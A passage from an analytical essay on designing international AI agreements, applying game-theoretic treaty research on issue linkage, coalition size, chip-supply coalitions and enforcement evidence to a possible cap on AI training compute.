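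Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. How much a new rule adds to this conflict depends on whether it takes inspectors into places that the existing rules do not, and on what else those places contain. Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, so any loss of secrets would be additional.

### Disputes over what counts as a breach

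A clause can also weaken an agreement if the parties can't tell whether anyone has broken it. Coe and Vaynman model monitoring that sometimes misses a violation but never raises a false alarm. They note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

As another invented example using Gan's payoffs, suppose that a complying state has a 20 per cent chance of being mistaken for a cheat, after which its rival restarts the race. Complying is then worth 2.2 on average instead of 2.5, and deterring a real breach takes a 45 per cent chance of detection instead of 32. The monitoring needed rises to 0.0505 findings a month. Each state now gains only 1.2 by cooperating, so it will support no more than 0.0444, and the agreement fails.

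False alarms of this kind can come from loose wording, such as a promise to develop AI "responsibly", or from a precise rule about something that looks like a permitted activity. Between the wars, for example, limits on military aircraft could have been written precisely, but factories that built commercial aircraft could soon switch to military ones. American officials ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended and the military one began.

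Broad agreements tend to include clauses that nobody can enforce. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) reports a comparison of 14 European Union trade agreements with 14 signed by the United States. The European agreements contained almost four times as many commitments on subjects outside WTO rules, but many of these had no legal force, which the researchers called "legal inflation". Most of the enforceable clauses dealt with subjects close to existing trade rules. The comparison does not show that the unenforceable clauses weakened the others. An unenforceable promise may do little harm if nobody punishes a breach, but it becomes dangerous when an alleged breach can bring down the rest of the agreement.

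### Pooled punishments

The same connection between clauses can also hold an agreement together. In the economist Maggi's classification, which Conconi uses, enforcement linkage means that a state that breaks a rule on one subject faces sanctions on another. Negotiation linkage means bargaining over several subjects at once. Participation linkage uses one agreement to draw states into another, so it concerns membership rather than scope.

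In the following invented example, each number is either the value to a government of breaking a rule now or the value of the cooperation it would lose later.

| What the government breaks | Gain now | Loss later | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, punished separately | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| B, punished separately | 4 | 3 | No |
| A and B, punished together | 7 | 8 | Yes |

If each rule has its own punishment, the government follows A and breaks B. If breaking either rule ends cooperation on both, a government that intends to cheat might as well break both, but it would still lose more than it gained, because A has 2 to spare and B is short by only 1. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) calls the surplus on A "slack enforcing power", meaning the expected loss from punishment minus the expected gain from cheating. The paper models two countries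 that repeatedly face prisoner's dilemmas on several subjects, and finds that a single "grand" agreement is best when the countries are alike and the subjects don't affect one another.

Governments have used linkage of this kind. The WTO allowed Ecuador to ignore its intellectual property obligations towards the European Union in retaliation for European restrictions on bananas, as Limão (2002) notes in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*. A small economy that raises tariffs on a large partner mostly hurts itself, so its only credible threat may be on another subject.

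Linking agreements helps only if one of them carries more punishment than it needs to deter cheating. Linking two copies of B would not deter cheating, because a country that cheated on both would gain 8 and lose 6. Conconi reports a general version of this result, which Bernheim and Whinston proved for companies that collude in several markets. If the linked subjects are identical and separate, linking them raises the temptation and the punishment in the same proportion.

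Negotiators may also have already used the surplus. Suppose they had tightened rule A until a party would gain 5 and lose 5 by breaking it. Breaking both rules would then bring a gain of 9 and a loss of 8, and the parties could keep B only by relaxing one of the rules. Limão finds that this happens whenever the two policies are independent and one is easier to enforce than the other. Linking trade to the environment, for example, could bring stricter environmental standards but higher tariffs.

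Linkage can create additional enforcement when the subjects interact. Limão and Spagnolo describe this condition in different terms, and one might not use "complements" for the same cases as the other. In both accounts, linkage helps when breaking two rules together gains less than the sum of breaking each alone. With AI rules, breaking both may often gain more than that sum, because a secret training run needs hidden chips, and hidden chips are worth more to a government that intends a secret run. If breaking both rules in the example gained 10 instead of 7, the linked agreement would fail.

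Putting the two rules in separate treaties would not solve this, because a government could still break both at once. Spagnolo finds that separation can help if governments assign each subject to an independent agency, so that nobody can coordinate the cheating. Such independence is plausible for a central bank and a trade ministry, but much less so for a secret national AI programme.

### Closing the way around a rule

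A narrow rule also leaves governments free to pursue the same advantage by other means. Suppose that, in Gan's example, a lawful substitute for training large models were worth 2.9 to a state while its rival held back, compared with 3.2 for an unanswered breakout and 2.5 for restraint. The state would use the substitute, and its rival would have the same reason to do so. The race would continue even though inspectors found no violations.

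The most direct argument for wider scope is that states can shift their efforts to activities a narrow agreement does not cover, which more inspectors would not prevent. According to Coe and Vaynman, the warship treaties between the wars reduced spending on large ships for over a decade, while the great powers continued to arm in other ways. Coe and Vaynman do not show that the powers moved money from ships to aircraft, so the treaties' effect on other arming is unclear. For AI, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must cover small centres as well as large ones. They chose this pessimistic assumption to test whether verification would still work.

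Widening a rule can sometimes make it easier to check. Limits on military vehicles failed between the wars, but Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Inspectors would not have needed to tell them apart, and intelligence alone might have been enough to detect cheating. But states would have had to give up cars, lorries and tractors. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses and states do not want to lose the valuable civilian ones. A ban on all large clusters of AI chips would be simpler to police than a ban on using them to train certain models, but it would also stop much ordinary business.

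### Trading one subject for another

Each government also needs a reason to sign. Suppose a pause is worth 2 to one state and −1 to its rival, while a trade deal is worth −1 to the first state and 2 to the rival. Each state would reject one of the deals on its own, but both gain 1 from the two together. Trager (2024) notes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that, in the literature on crisis bargaining, linking issues can produce an agreement that both sides prefer to conflict when no single issue would, especially if they disagree about which issue matters most.

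A trade of this kind also helps with compliance, but by less than its value suggests. In the unequal version of Gan's example, the follower expects to get only 40 per cent of the control in an open race, so deterring it takes a 43 per cent chance of detection. If the leader gives it a benefit worth 0.3 for as long as the leader knows of no violation, the required chance falls only to 39 per cent, because a follower that cheats undetected keeps the benefit. Lowering the required chance to 32 per cent, the figure for equal states, would take a benefit worth about 0.9. Extra chips would be a poor benefit to offer, because they would help the follower catch up sooner and leave the leader less time to respond to a breakout.

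Larger packages also take longer to negotiate. Conconi suggests that bargaining costs help explain why linkage is fairly uncommon and appears more often in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. Some governments also resist linkage because they would have more bargaining power if each issue were negotiated separately.

### When a broader agreement deters better

Pooled punishment can also reduce the inspection burden. The minor clause adds 0.15 to the gain from cooperating and needs 0.0319 findings a month if the parties punish breaches separately. If a timely finding on either obligation instead ends cooperation on both, a state that breaks the minor clause risks 1.65 for a gain of 0.07, so a 4 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The pause itself needs slightly less monitoring, because a state that breaks out now also loses the minor clause's benefits. The two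 obligations together need 0.0329 findings a month and the states will fund up to 0.0611, so an agreement that failed under separate punishments now holds easily. The same monitoring also deters a state from breaking both obligations at once.

Almost all of that saving comes from the threat to abandon the pause over a minor breach. The deceived state would lose 1.5 by carrying out this threat, so its rival might not believe it. If a breach of the minor clause could end at most that clause, and only a breakout could end cooperation on both obligations, the agreement would need 0.0614 findings a month and would just fail. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids acting on violations to protect the arms control process. If that is right, adding subjects could weaken enforcement, because a government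 would have more to protect by ignoring violations.

Linked punishments can also spread a failure. *Linkage Politics* describes how a defection in one repeated game can cause cooperation to break down in another. If a false alarm about a vague clause could end the pause, both states would be safer leaving the clause out or punishing its breaches separately.

Adding an obligation weakens deterrence when it needs its own inspections, would expose unrelated secrets, or is worded so loosely that honest governments could be accused of breaking it. A ban on military uses of AI could easily have all three problems if negotiators attached it to a training pause. Adding an obligation strengthens deterrence when the same inspections cover both obligations, when the new one rules out an easy substitute for the banned activity, or when it gives the parties a punishment they would be willing to use. The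 same inspections can cover matched safety research if inspectors already have access to the data centres. Extending the pause to smaller sites rules out a substitute but adds places to inspect, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the gain from an undetected breakout, or raises the value of restraint, enough to justify the extra inspectors.

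## How many countries have to join?

Suppose negotiators have agreed on a single rule, such as a cap on training runs, and must decide which governments to bring in. States are free to refuse a treaty, so a government that stays out breaks no promise. But it can benefit from the safety that other countries' restraint provides, or use that restraint to overtake them, and both possibilities make signing less attractive. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, distinguishes the temptation to stay out from the temptation to sign and then cheat, and notes that models usually cover one and assume the other doesn't occur. Gan's two-state game covers only cheating.

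### Why a coalition stops growing

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) studies treaties that no outside authority enforces and that members can renegotiate at any time. In a simple case of its model, a country that holds back loses 1, and every country gains 0.3, including that country and those that do nothing. A country acting alone would lose 0.7 overall, so without a treaty no country holds back. The payoffs below are for a world of 200 countries.

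| Countries that hold back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to every other country |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 59.0 | – |

Four countries is the smallest group that gains by acting together. If one member left, the other three would lose 0.1 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would drop from 0.2 to 0. No member therefore leaves. A fifth country would get 1.2 by staying out and 0.5 by joining, so it stays out. This holds whether the world has ten countries or 200. With 200, the treaty produces a total benefit of 236, about 2 per cent of what universal restraint would produce.

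Ten countries might try to hold an agreement together by threatening to end it if any of them left. But if one did leave, the other nine would get 1.7 each by continuing and nothing by ending it, so they would continue, and the country that left would get 2.7 instead of 2.0. Barrett therefore counts a punishment as credible only if the countries imposing it would not jointly prefer to skip it. Finus describes other models in which any departure makes the treaty collapse. Full membership can be stable in these models, but he thinks they explain little about the trouble governments have in cooperating.

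The stable group is smaller when more is at stake. If each country's restraint gave every country 0.6 instead of 0.3, the group would have only two members. If it gave 0.02, the group would have 51 members, but universal restraint would be worth only 3 to each country instead of 59.

Barrett also argues that a treaty that deters countries from leaving needs nothing more to deter them from cheating, since a cheat can do no more harm than a country that has left. He assumes that every country can see what the others do. If a member of the group of four cheated in secret, it would get 0.9 instead of 0.2, and discovery would bring it down to 0. The condition from Gan's game then requires a 78 per cent chance of timely detection. In a group of ten, a cheat would get 2.7 instead of 2.0, and a 26 per cent chance would be enough if discovery ended the treaty, but the other nine would keep it going.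 Larger groups therefore have more to lose if the treaty ends, but are less able to make a believable threat to end it.

Several small treaties might do better than one. In the example, a second group of four could form beside the first, and its members would get 1.4 each instead of 1.2 as bystanders. An article on VoxEU summarises a study by Osmani and Tol, who found that a second treaty helps noticeably when there are few countries and hardly at all when there are many. The article recommends that climate negotiators deal only with the twenty or so largest emitters.

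### Asking less of more countries

Countries in Barrett's example hold back completely or not at all. If they can choose how much to hold back, they may accept a shallower treaty to gain members. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett uses a somewhat weaker assumption about rationality than usual and finds that countries will often do better with the best terms they will all sign than with a deep treaty among a few. He calls the treaty that all of them sign "broad but shallow", meaning broad in membership.

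Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives a simple version with numbers. Members decide together how much each will do, and a weight w measures how far they count the benefits to one another. At w = 1 they count them fully, which makes the deepest treaty, and a lower w makes a shallower one. A country gains by joining only if the group, including itself, has at most 1 + 2/w members. If a unit of effort is worth 1 to every other country and x units cost x²/2, the largest stable treaties look like this:

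| Weight on other members | Members | Effort by each member | Total effort | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 2 | 22 | 18 |

Each member does the same amount in all three treaties, because the lower weight in a shallower bargain reduces its effort and the larger membership raises it again. Finus and Maus's *Modesty may pay!* likewise finds that modest targets can increase participation and make treaties more successful.

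A shallow treaty loses its advantage when there are no more countries to attract. If only five countries mattered, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 would cut each member's effort from 2 to 0.8 and its payoff from 6 to 2.9. If only two mattered, they would do best with the deepest treaty. Harstad adds that a deep treaty is better when many countries would join on any terms. Ten such countries would each get a payoff of 40.5 from the deepest treaty, more than twice what each of eleven countries would get from the shallow one.

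Shallow treaties are also easier to keep. Harstad finds that members will comply only if the weight w is at most twice the discount factor, the value that a government puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A government with a discount factor of 0.4 would keep a treaty with a weight of 0.5 but cheat on the deepest one. However, this calculation assumes that every member would give up for good after one violation, a threat that Barrett would not find credible in a large group.

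*Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) offers a different explanation for large, shallow treaties. Governments often want their successors to act responsibly but prefer to put off the cost themselves, and a treaty can bind those successors. The working paper, which uses environmental policy as its example, shows that when governments have this bias towards the present, there is always a shallow treaty with many members that leaves every country better off than a deep one with few. If governments value everything after the present at 90 per cent, all of them will accept a duty to do up to 22 per cent more than they otherwise would, even if nobody does more in return. Without the bias, no country signs such a treaty.

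The result for deep treaties is less encouraging for AI. The bias adds many members only when most of the harm falls on the country that causes it. When the harm falls equally on every country, as it would if an AI system escaped human control, the formula gives at most three members, however strong the bias. The self-binding motive also depends on the duty starting after the present government has had its turn, and a government that expects superintelligence within a few years might not want to wait.

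### Different limits for different countries

One common case for keeping membership small assumes that a treaty sets one policy for everybody. Gilligan examines a model by Downs and colleagues in which countries vote on a single permitted level of pollution. If eleven countries take part, the vote settles on the level that the sixth-cleanest prefers. If only the five cleanest take part, it settles on the stricter level that the third-cleanest prefers. Gilligan shows that this trade-off between membership and strictness disappears if each country can have its own limit, because a lenient limit for a reluctant country does not loosen anyone else's.

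In Gilligan's numerical example, four countries would each emit 1 unit if left alone, and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the first four leaves total emissions at 3.465. When the fifth joins, it cuts its own emissions only to 1.34, but the others cut further in return and the total falls to 2.182. The fifth country would be better off outside, and it signs only because Gilligan assumes that no treaty starts until every invited country accepts. He therefore shows that reluctant members need not weaken a treaty, but he assumes away Barrett's problem of getting them to join.

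A large membership can also be a drawback when decisions require consensus. Gilligan cites the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, as a treaty that admitted protectionist countries without any debate over depth. Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, argues that because the GATT and the WTO work by consensus, they became less effective at promoting trade as they grew. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires consensus for every proactive decision of its Executive Council, so adding countries to its coalition would probably be safer than adding members to the council.

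A cap on training compute would constrain some countries much more than others. A country with no large cluster gives up only the option to exceed the cap later, so admitting it creates little pressure to raise the cap. The trade-off between broad membership and a strict cap therefore applies mainly to the few governments with big AI programmes. Gilligan's remedy of setting different limits for different countries works poorly for them. A polluter's partial cut still helps its neighbours, but a higher cap for one AI power would give it a lead over the others. The United States and China would probably each insist on the same cap, so whichever was more reluctant to accept a strict one would have the most influence over its level.

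### Which countries could break a cap

In Barrett's model, restraint by any country is equally useful, but for AI it matters whether every country able to train a dangerous system has stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these countries loses 1 by pausing and gains 5 only if all of them pause. They then face a trust dilemma, in which no country has a reason to leave while the others stay, whether the group has two members or twenty. Barrett (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about climate catastrophe: treaties can easily coordinate countries that know the threshold for certain, if the benefits of avoiding catastrophe are high relative to the costs.

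Neither condition is certain to hold for AI. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, so a government may believe that one more training run is harmless and again be tempted to stay out. Countries also have more reason to doubt that all the others will comply as the group grows. In the invented example, a country should pause if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that all the others will. If each of them is 90 per cent likely to comply, independently of the rest, the chance that they all do is 59 per cent with five others and 12 per cent with twenty. A larger group of capable countries therefore needs better verification to stay together.

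Very few countries hold most of the world's AI compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States. About 10 per cent was in China, including chips made there, and the remaining 18 per cent or so was in other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

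These shares are a better guide to who would win a race than to who could break a cap. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes under four months on ten thousand chips about as fast as an H100. Those chips are only about 0.06 per cent of the world's stock, and many countries could assemble them. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time would take a million chips, or 6 per cent of the stock, which few countries outside the United States and China could spare. An agreement with a lower cap therefore needs more members, because more countries could break the cap. Two governments might be enough to police a very high cap, but that cap would also allow much more dangerous training.

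The number of countries needed depends partly on whether the agreement places duties on companies or on territory. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the US government could apply a duty on companies to their foreign sites, while a duty on territory would need the host governments to sign. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, counts almost 24 gigawatts of planned sites outside the United States, China and Europe, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031. It also lists plans for sites of several hundred megawatts in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan. Even at 2 kilowatts a chip, a 200-megawatt site could run 100,000 chips, ten times as many as the smaller run needs.

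Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries that chips pass through may therefore matter to an agreement even if they train no large models.

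### Restraining countries that stay out

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the superintelligence agreement. In response to the objection that countries outside it would carry on, the team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could hold them back. Members would stop selling chips and specialised manufacturing equipment to non-members, whose existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also gather their own chips in monitored clusters, so that outsiders could not rent them remotely for banned training runs. They would forbid their citizens to fund or assist banned research anywhere, to stop researchers and laboratories from moving abroad.

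MIRI pairs these restrictions with reasons to join, such as access to the coalition's clusters for beneficial uses and help with costs for poorer countries. It expects monitoring to be most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work, so it wants the United States and China to join early and pay for most of the monitoring.

Barrett's example shows why this could work. Once four countries have joined, every further country gains 0.7 by staying out, however many members there are. If an outsider lost more than 0.7 by being denied chips, or if membership brought benefits worth more than that, every country would join. Barrett argues that threatening to restrict trade can sustain cooperation where threatening to stop providing the shared benefit cannot, and says that trade sanctions kept countries from staying outside the Montreal Protocol, the treaty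 that protects the ozone layer.

Refusing to sell chips also has an advantage over ordinary trade sanctions. It directly reduces what an outsider can train, so the coalition has some reason to keep refusing even if the outsider never gives in. The main risk is the supplier's own interest in selling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

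The coalition would also need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, home to most of the few firms that make the hardware. China claims Taiwan and would be unlikely to accept it as an equal party, and the draft agreement acknowledges that Taiwan's position complicates the plan. Negotiators would have to find a way to bring Taiwan's factories under the rules without settling Taiwan's status.

MIRI accepts that better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, though it thinks a country with little compute would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage. The obsolescence of older chips may also help the coalition less than MIRI suggests. Stanford HAI reports that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that had 5 per cent of the total and could buy no more chips would have about 0.5 per cent two years later, but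 any chips still working could do as large a training run as before. The coalition would have to wait for them to break down or act against them.

### Objections to a chip coalition

Governments may refuse on principle to let a foreign coalition decide what they can compute. MIRI's draft would allow protective measures, from sanctions up to disabling hardware, against any country moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. Treaties normally impose no duties on states that stay out of them. Concern about depending on foreign technology already exists without a coalition. *Stack battles*, an analysis from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, identifies the central strategic question for European policymakers as whether a partial technology strategy can bring real sovereignty or only make Europe less dependent.

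Excluded countries might also resent the arrangement and organise against it. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the other parties give them up, and a chip agreement that let its founders go on building advanced AI would invite the same complaint about unequal terms. MIRI's plan is less open to this complaint because the founders would have to stop too, but outsiders would still depend on chips that the founders supervise and could withhold.

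The best-supported objection is that refusing to sell chips encourages other countries to make their own. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed. This shows that export controls can create a protected market for a domestic supplier, though some of the increase comes from growing Chinese demand for AI.

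So far the independent supply is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory, and to reach about 11 per cent in 2028 even if it smuggles in ten times China's own supply. It expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times by 2028, but also expects Nvidia's chips to get more computing out of each unit of memory.

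These percentages are more reassuring to someone who worries about losing a race than to someone who wants to enforce a cap. If Nvidia sold ten million H100-equivalents in a year, 1 per cent of them would be 100,000, enough for ten clusters that could each finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in four months. China's membership therefore matters for more than its 10 per cent of the world's compute. As a member, it could withhold Huawei's chips from outsiders and would have less reason to hurry their development. If China stayed out, the coalition could slow its progress, but doing so would give China, the only country with a serious alternative supply of chips, more reason to expand that supply and sell to others.

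## What do studies of many treaties show about enforcement?

In the models in the earlier sections, a state keeps a costly promise because it expects other states to respond if it doesn't. In the 1990s, a group of scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most treaties do not work this way. Downs and colleagues call this group the managerial school. Its central finding was that states generally keep their treaties, even though other states hardly ever punish violators.

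When a state falls short of its treaty obligations, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a government that lacks the means to do what it promised, or social and economic changes beyond its control. They recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. They think punishment risks a long exchange of retaliation, and that only major powers can impose sanctions alone. They also argue that openness can deter deliberate cheating without sanctions, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less by cheating. If that is right, an AI agreement needs good inspectors but no agreed penalties.

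### Easy treaties and good records

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but dispute the reason. They compare states to a school orchestra that stops rehearsing, which may make no more mistakes because it switches to easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance may only reflect shallow treaties.

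In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Each would gain in the short run by breaking a deal to cut tariffs, so the deal lasts only if cheating brings a long enough return to high tariffs. A 5 per cent cut needs a threat of two periods of high tariffs. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even a threat of permanent high tariffs supports a cut of only about 37 per cent.

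The rarity of punishment is also weak evidence that enforcement is irrelevant. Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that a threat that works never has to be carried out. Quiet settlements are just as hard to interpret. A state may settle a dispute privately because it fears the formal procedure, much as a defendant accepts a plea bargain to avoid a trial. Vague wording and lack of means can also be deliberate. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause unclear because they could not agree on it, and a government that lacks inspectors may have decided not to hire them.

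### Fifty environmental agreements

To find evidence that did not depend on counting violations or punishments, Downs and his co-authors read the texts of fifty environmental agreements from a United Nations register and sorted them by how they provide for a response to violations. All fifty were in force and signed by the United States.

| Response to a violation in the treaty text | Number of agreements |
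|---|---|
| None, or only non-binding arbitration | 35 |
| Too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action" | 5 |
| A specific sanction or sanctioning procedure, fines, or enforcement in domestic law | 10 |

The researchers also scored each agreement for enforcement and depth. The depth score measured how far members' behaviour had changed between the signing and recent published accounts of the treaty's impact, not what the treaty required. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in one score therefore account for about 55 per cent of the variation in the other (0.74 squared).

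Downs takes this correlation as a sign that states want stronger penalties before they agree to deeper cooperation. It could also arise if penalties made governments change their behaviour more, since the depth score measures actual change, or if governments that already planned to change were more willing to accept penalties. Because the score measures change from the time of signing, it includes changes that would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues had noted that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol.

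The sample leaves out treaties that never came into force or that the United States refused to sign, some of which may have failed because of their penalties. The correlation is also not direct evidence of compliance, because neither score records whether members kept their obligations. Downs calls the depth measure crude and the data a small first step.

A better test would compare many deep agreements that differed only in whether they had enforcement. Downs explains that this is nearly impossible because states seldom make deep agreements without enforcement. The few exceptions he found had poor records. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions often broke their ambitious, weakly enforced agreements. Members of the GATT repeatedly broke its trade rules when a losing party could still veto the ruling against it. Governments later removed that veto when they negotiated deeper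 trade commitments and created the WTO. These cases fit the theory, but there are only a handful of them.

### Starting soft or starting strict

Some scholars, whom Downs calls transformationalists, go further than the managerial school and argue that enforcement does harm. They believe taking part in an agreement leads governments to want more cooperation, and that threats keep governments away or make discussions hostile. They therefore recommend nearly universal membership, soft initial commitments, decisions by near-unanimity, and negotiation with states that don't comply.

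Fourteen of the fifty environmental agreements had all four features when states signed them. Downs compared these soft agreements with seven strict ones, which began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement and admitted others later. The median strict agreement brought significantly more cooperation than the median soft one, even after allowing for the number of members. Nearly a third of the soft agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. Membership of the strict agreements also grew by an average of 308 per cent, so strong enforcement had not kept new members from joining.

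The 308 per cent growth figure is less impressive than it looks, because a treaty that starts with ten members needs only about 31 more to reach it, while one that starts with nearly every country can barely grow. An average over seven agreements can also depend heavily on one or two of them. More importantly, the two groups differed in membership, depth, voting rules and enforcement, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered.

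Downs adds that starting with a few members works only if they gain a lot by acting without the others, which may not be true in security. A training cap without the United States or China would face this problem even if its members enforced it strictly.

### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examined treaties' results instead of compliance. A state can comply fully with a treaty that achieves nothing. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched eleven databases over a ten-year project, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. The team could combine the results of 82 of these studies, which covered 53 treaties.

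These studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). Suppose one treaty raises trade by 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.5, and another cuts pollution by 20 per cent with a standard error of 10. Their Z-statistics are 4 and 2. The smaller effect has the higher score because researchers estimated it more precisely. Comparing Z-statistics therefore shows how strong the evidence is that a treaty had an effect, not how much good it did.

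Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, find that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They report no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, but add that many of these treaties may lack rigorous studies, so the result does not prove that they all failed. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, which combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, also finds that the WTO and its predecessor raised trade on average, although individual estimates differ widely in size and even in direction.

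Outside trade and finance, the team looked at four kinds of treaty provision: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The team defined enforcement as specific penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. This definition excludes verification, which makes the result more useful because it separates the penalties for violations from the means of finding them.

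Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, according to Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. This doesn't necessarily support Chayes and Chayes, because countries can penalize each other even when a treaty has no penalty clause. For example, a country that loses exports can raise its own tariffs. Downs and colleagues report that between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT, without waiting for the GATT to act. A study that counts only written penalties would leave out this kind of retaliation.

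An AI agreement would probably have some unwritten penalties too, since a state that discovered a secret training run could restart its own programme. Restarting would be more dangerous for that state than imposing a tariff, so negotiators have less reason to assume that the penalty will be enough.

Treaties negotiated by fewer governments tended to have larger effects, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that provisions get weaker as more governments have to agree on them. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because negotiating changes how governments behave. If so, an agreement without legal force could also have an effect. But governments often sign treaties when they have already decided to change policy, and their behaviour would then improve around the signing even if the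 negotiations had no influence.

How far these findings apply to AI depends on which treaties the review left out. It covered only agreements among more than two countries, so its result for security does not reflect the American–Soviet arms treaties, the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

### Inspection without consequences

If openness deterred cheats by itself, as Chayes and Chayes argue, treaties with oversight or transparency provisions should have done better than treaties without them. Hoffman and colleagues found no such pattern. Gan's game offers a simple explanation. A state that breaks out and faces no response gets T, whether or not its rival finds out. Its expected payoff from cheating is

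qT + (1 − q)T = T,

so the chance of detection, q, drops out. With Gan's numbers, cheating pays 3.2 and complying pays 2.5 even if detection is certain. Better inspectors make no difference to that government until it believes that a finding will cost it something.

The evidence against oversight is weaker than this reasoning suggests. In many human rights and environmental treaties, oversight consists largely of committees reading governments' reports on themselves. Inspectors who could count chips or check a data centre's records would learn far more. The lack of a correlation may also reflect how few treaties researchers have studied, or how differently those treaties define oversight.

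Verification is no less important for an AI agreement despite this result, because any response to secret training depends on finding it in time. But someone who had to choose between spending more on inspectors and deciding in advance how to respond to violations could reasonably choose the second based on the review, at least if the inspectors could already produce convincing evidence.

### States choose which treaties to enforce

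Governments choose which treaties to sign and help choose the penalties, so penalties can correlate with good results even if the penalties have no effect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 governments are committed to keeping their promises and 40 are reluctant. The committed ones keep 90 per cent of their obligations and the reluctant ones keep 30 per cent, with or without penalties. Reluctant governments tend to avoid treaties with penalties, so 50 committed and 10 reluctant governments sign a treaty that has them, while 10 committed and 30 reluctant governments sign one that does not. Members keep 80 per cent of their obligations under the treaty with penalties and 45 per cent under the one without them, and the whole gap comes from who signed.

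Selection can also hide a real effect of penalties. Suppose one rule is tempting to break, and governments would comply with it 40 per cent of the time without penalties and 70 per cent of the time with them. They would comply with a second, easier rule 90 per cent of the time without penalties. If negotiators attach penalties only to the first rule, a researcher sees 70 per cent compliance with penalties and 90 per cent without. Penalties then seem to reduce compliance by 20 points, although they raise compliance with the first rule by 30.

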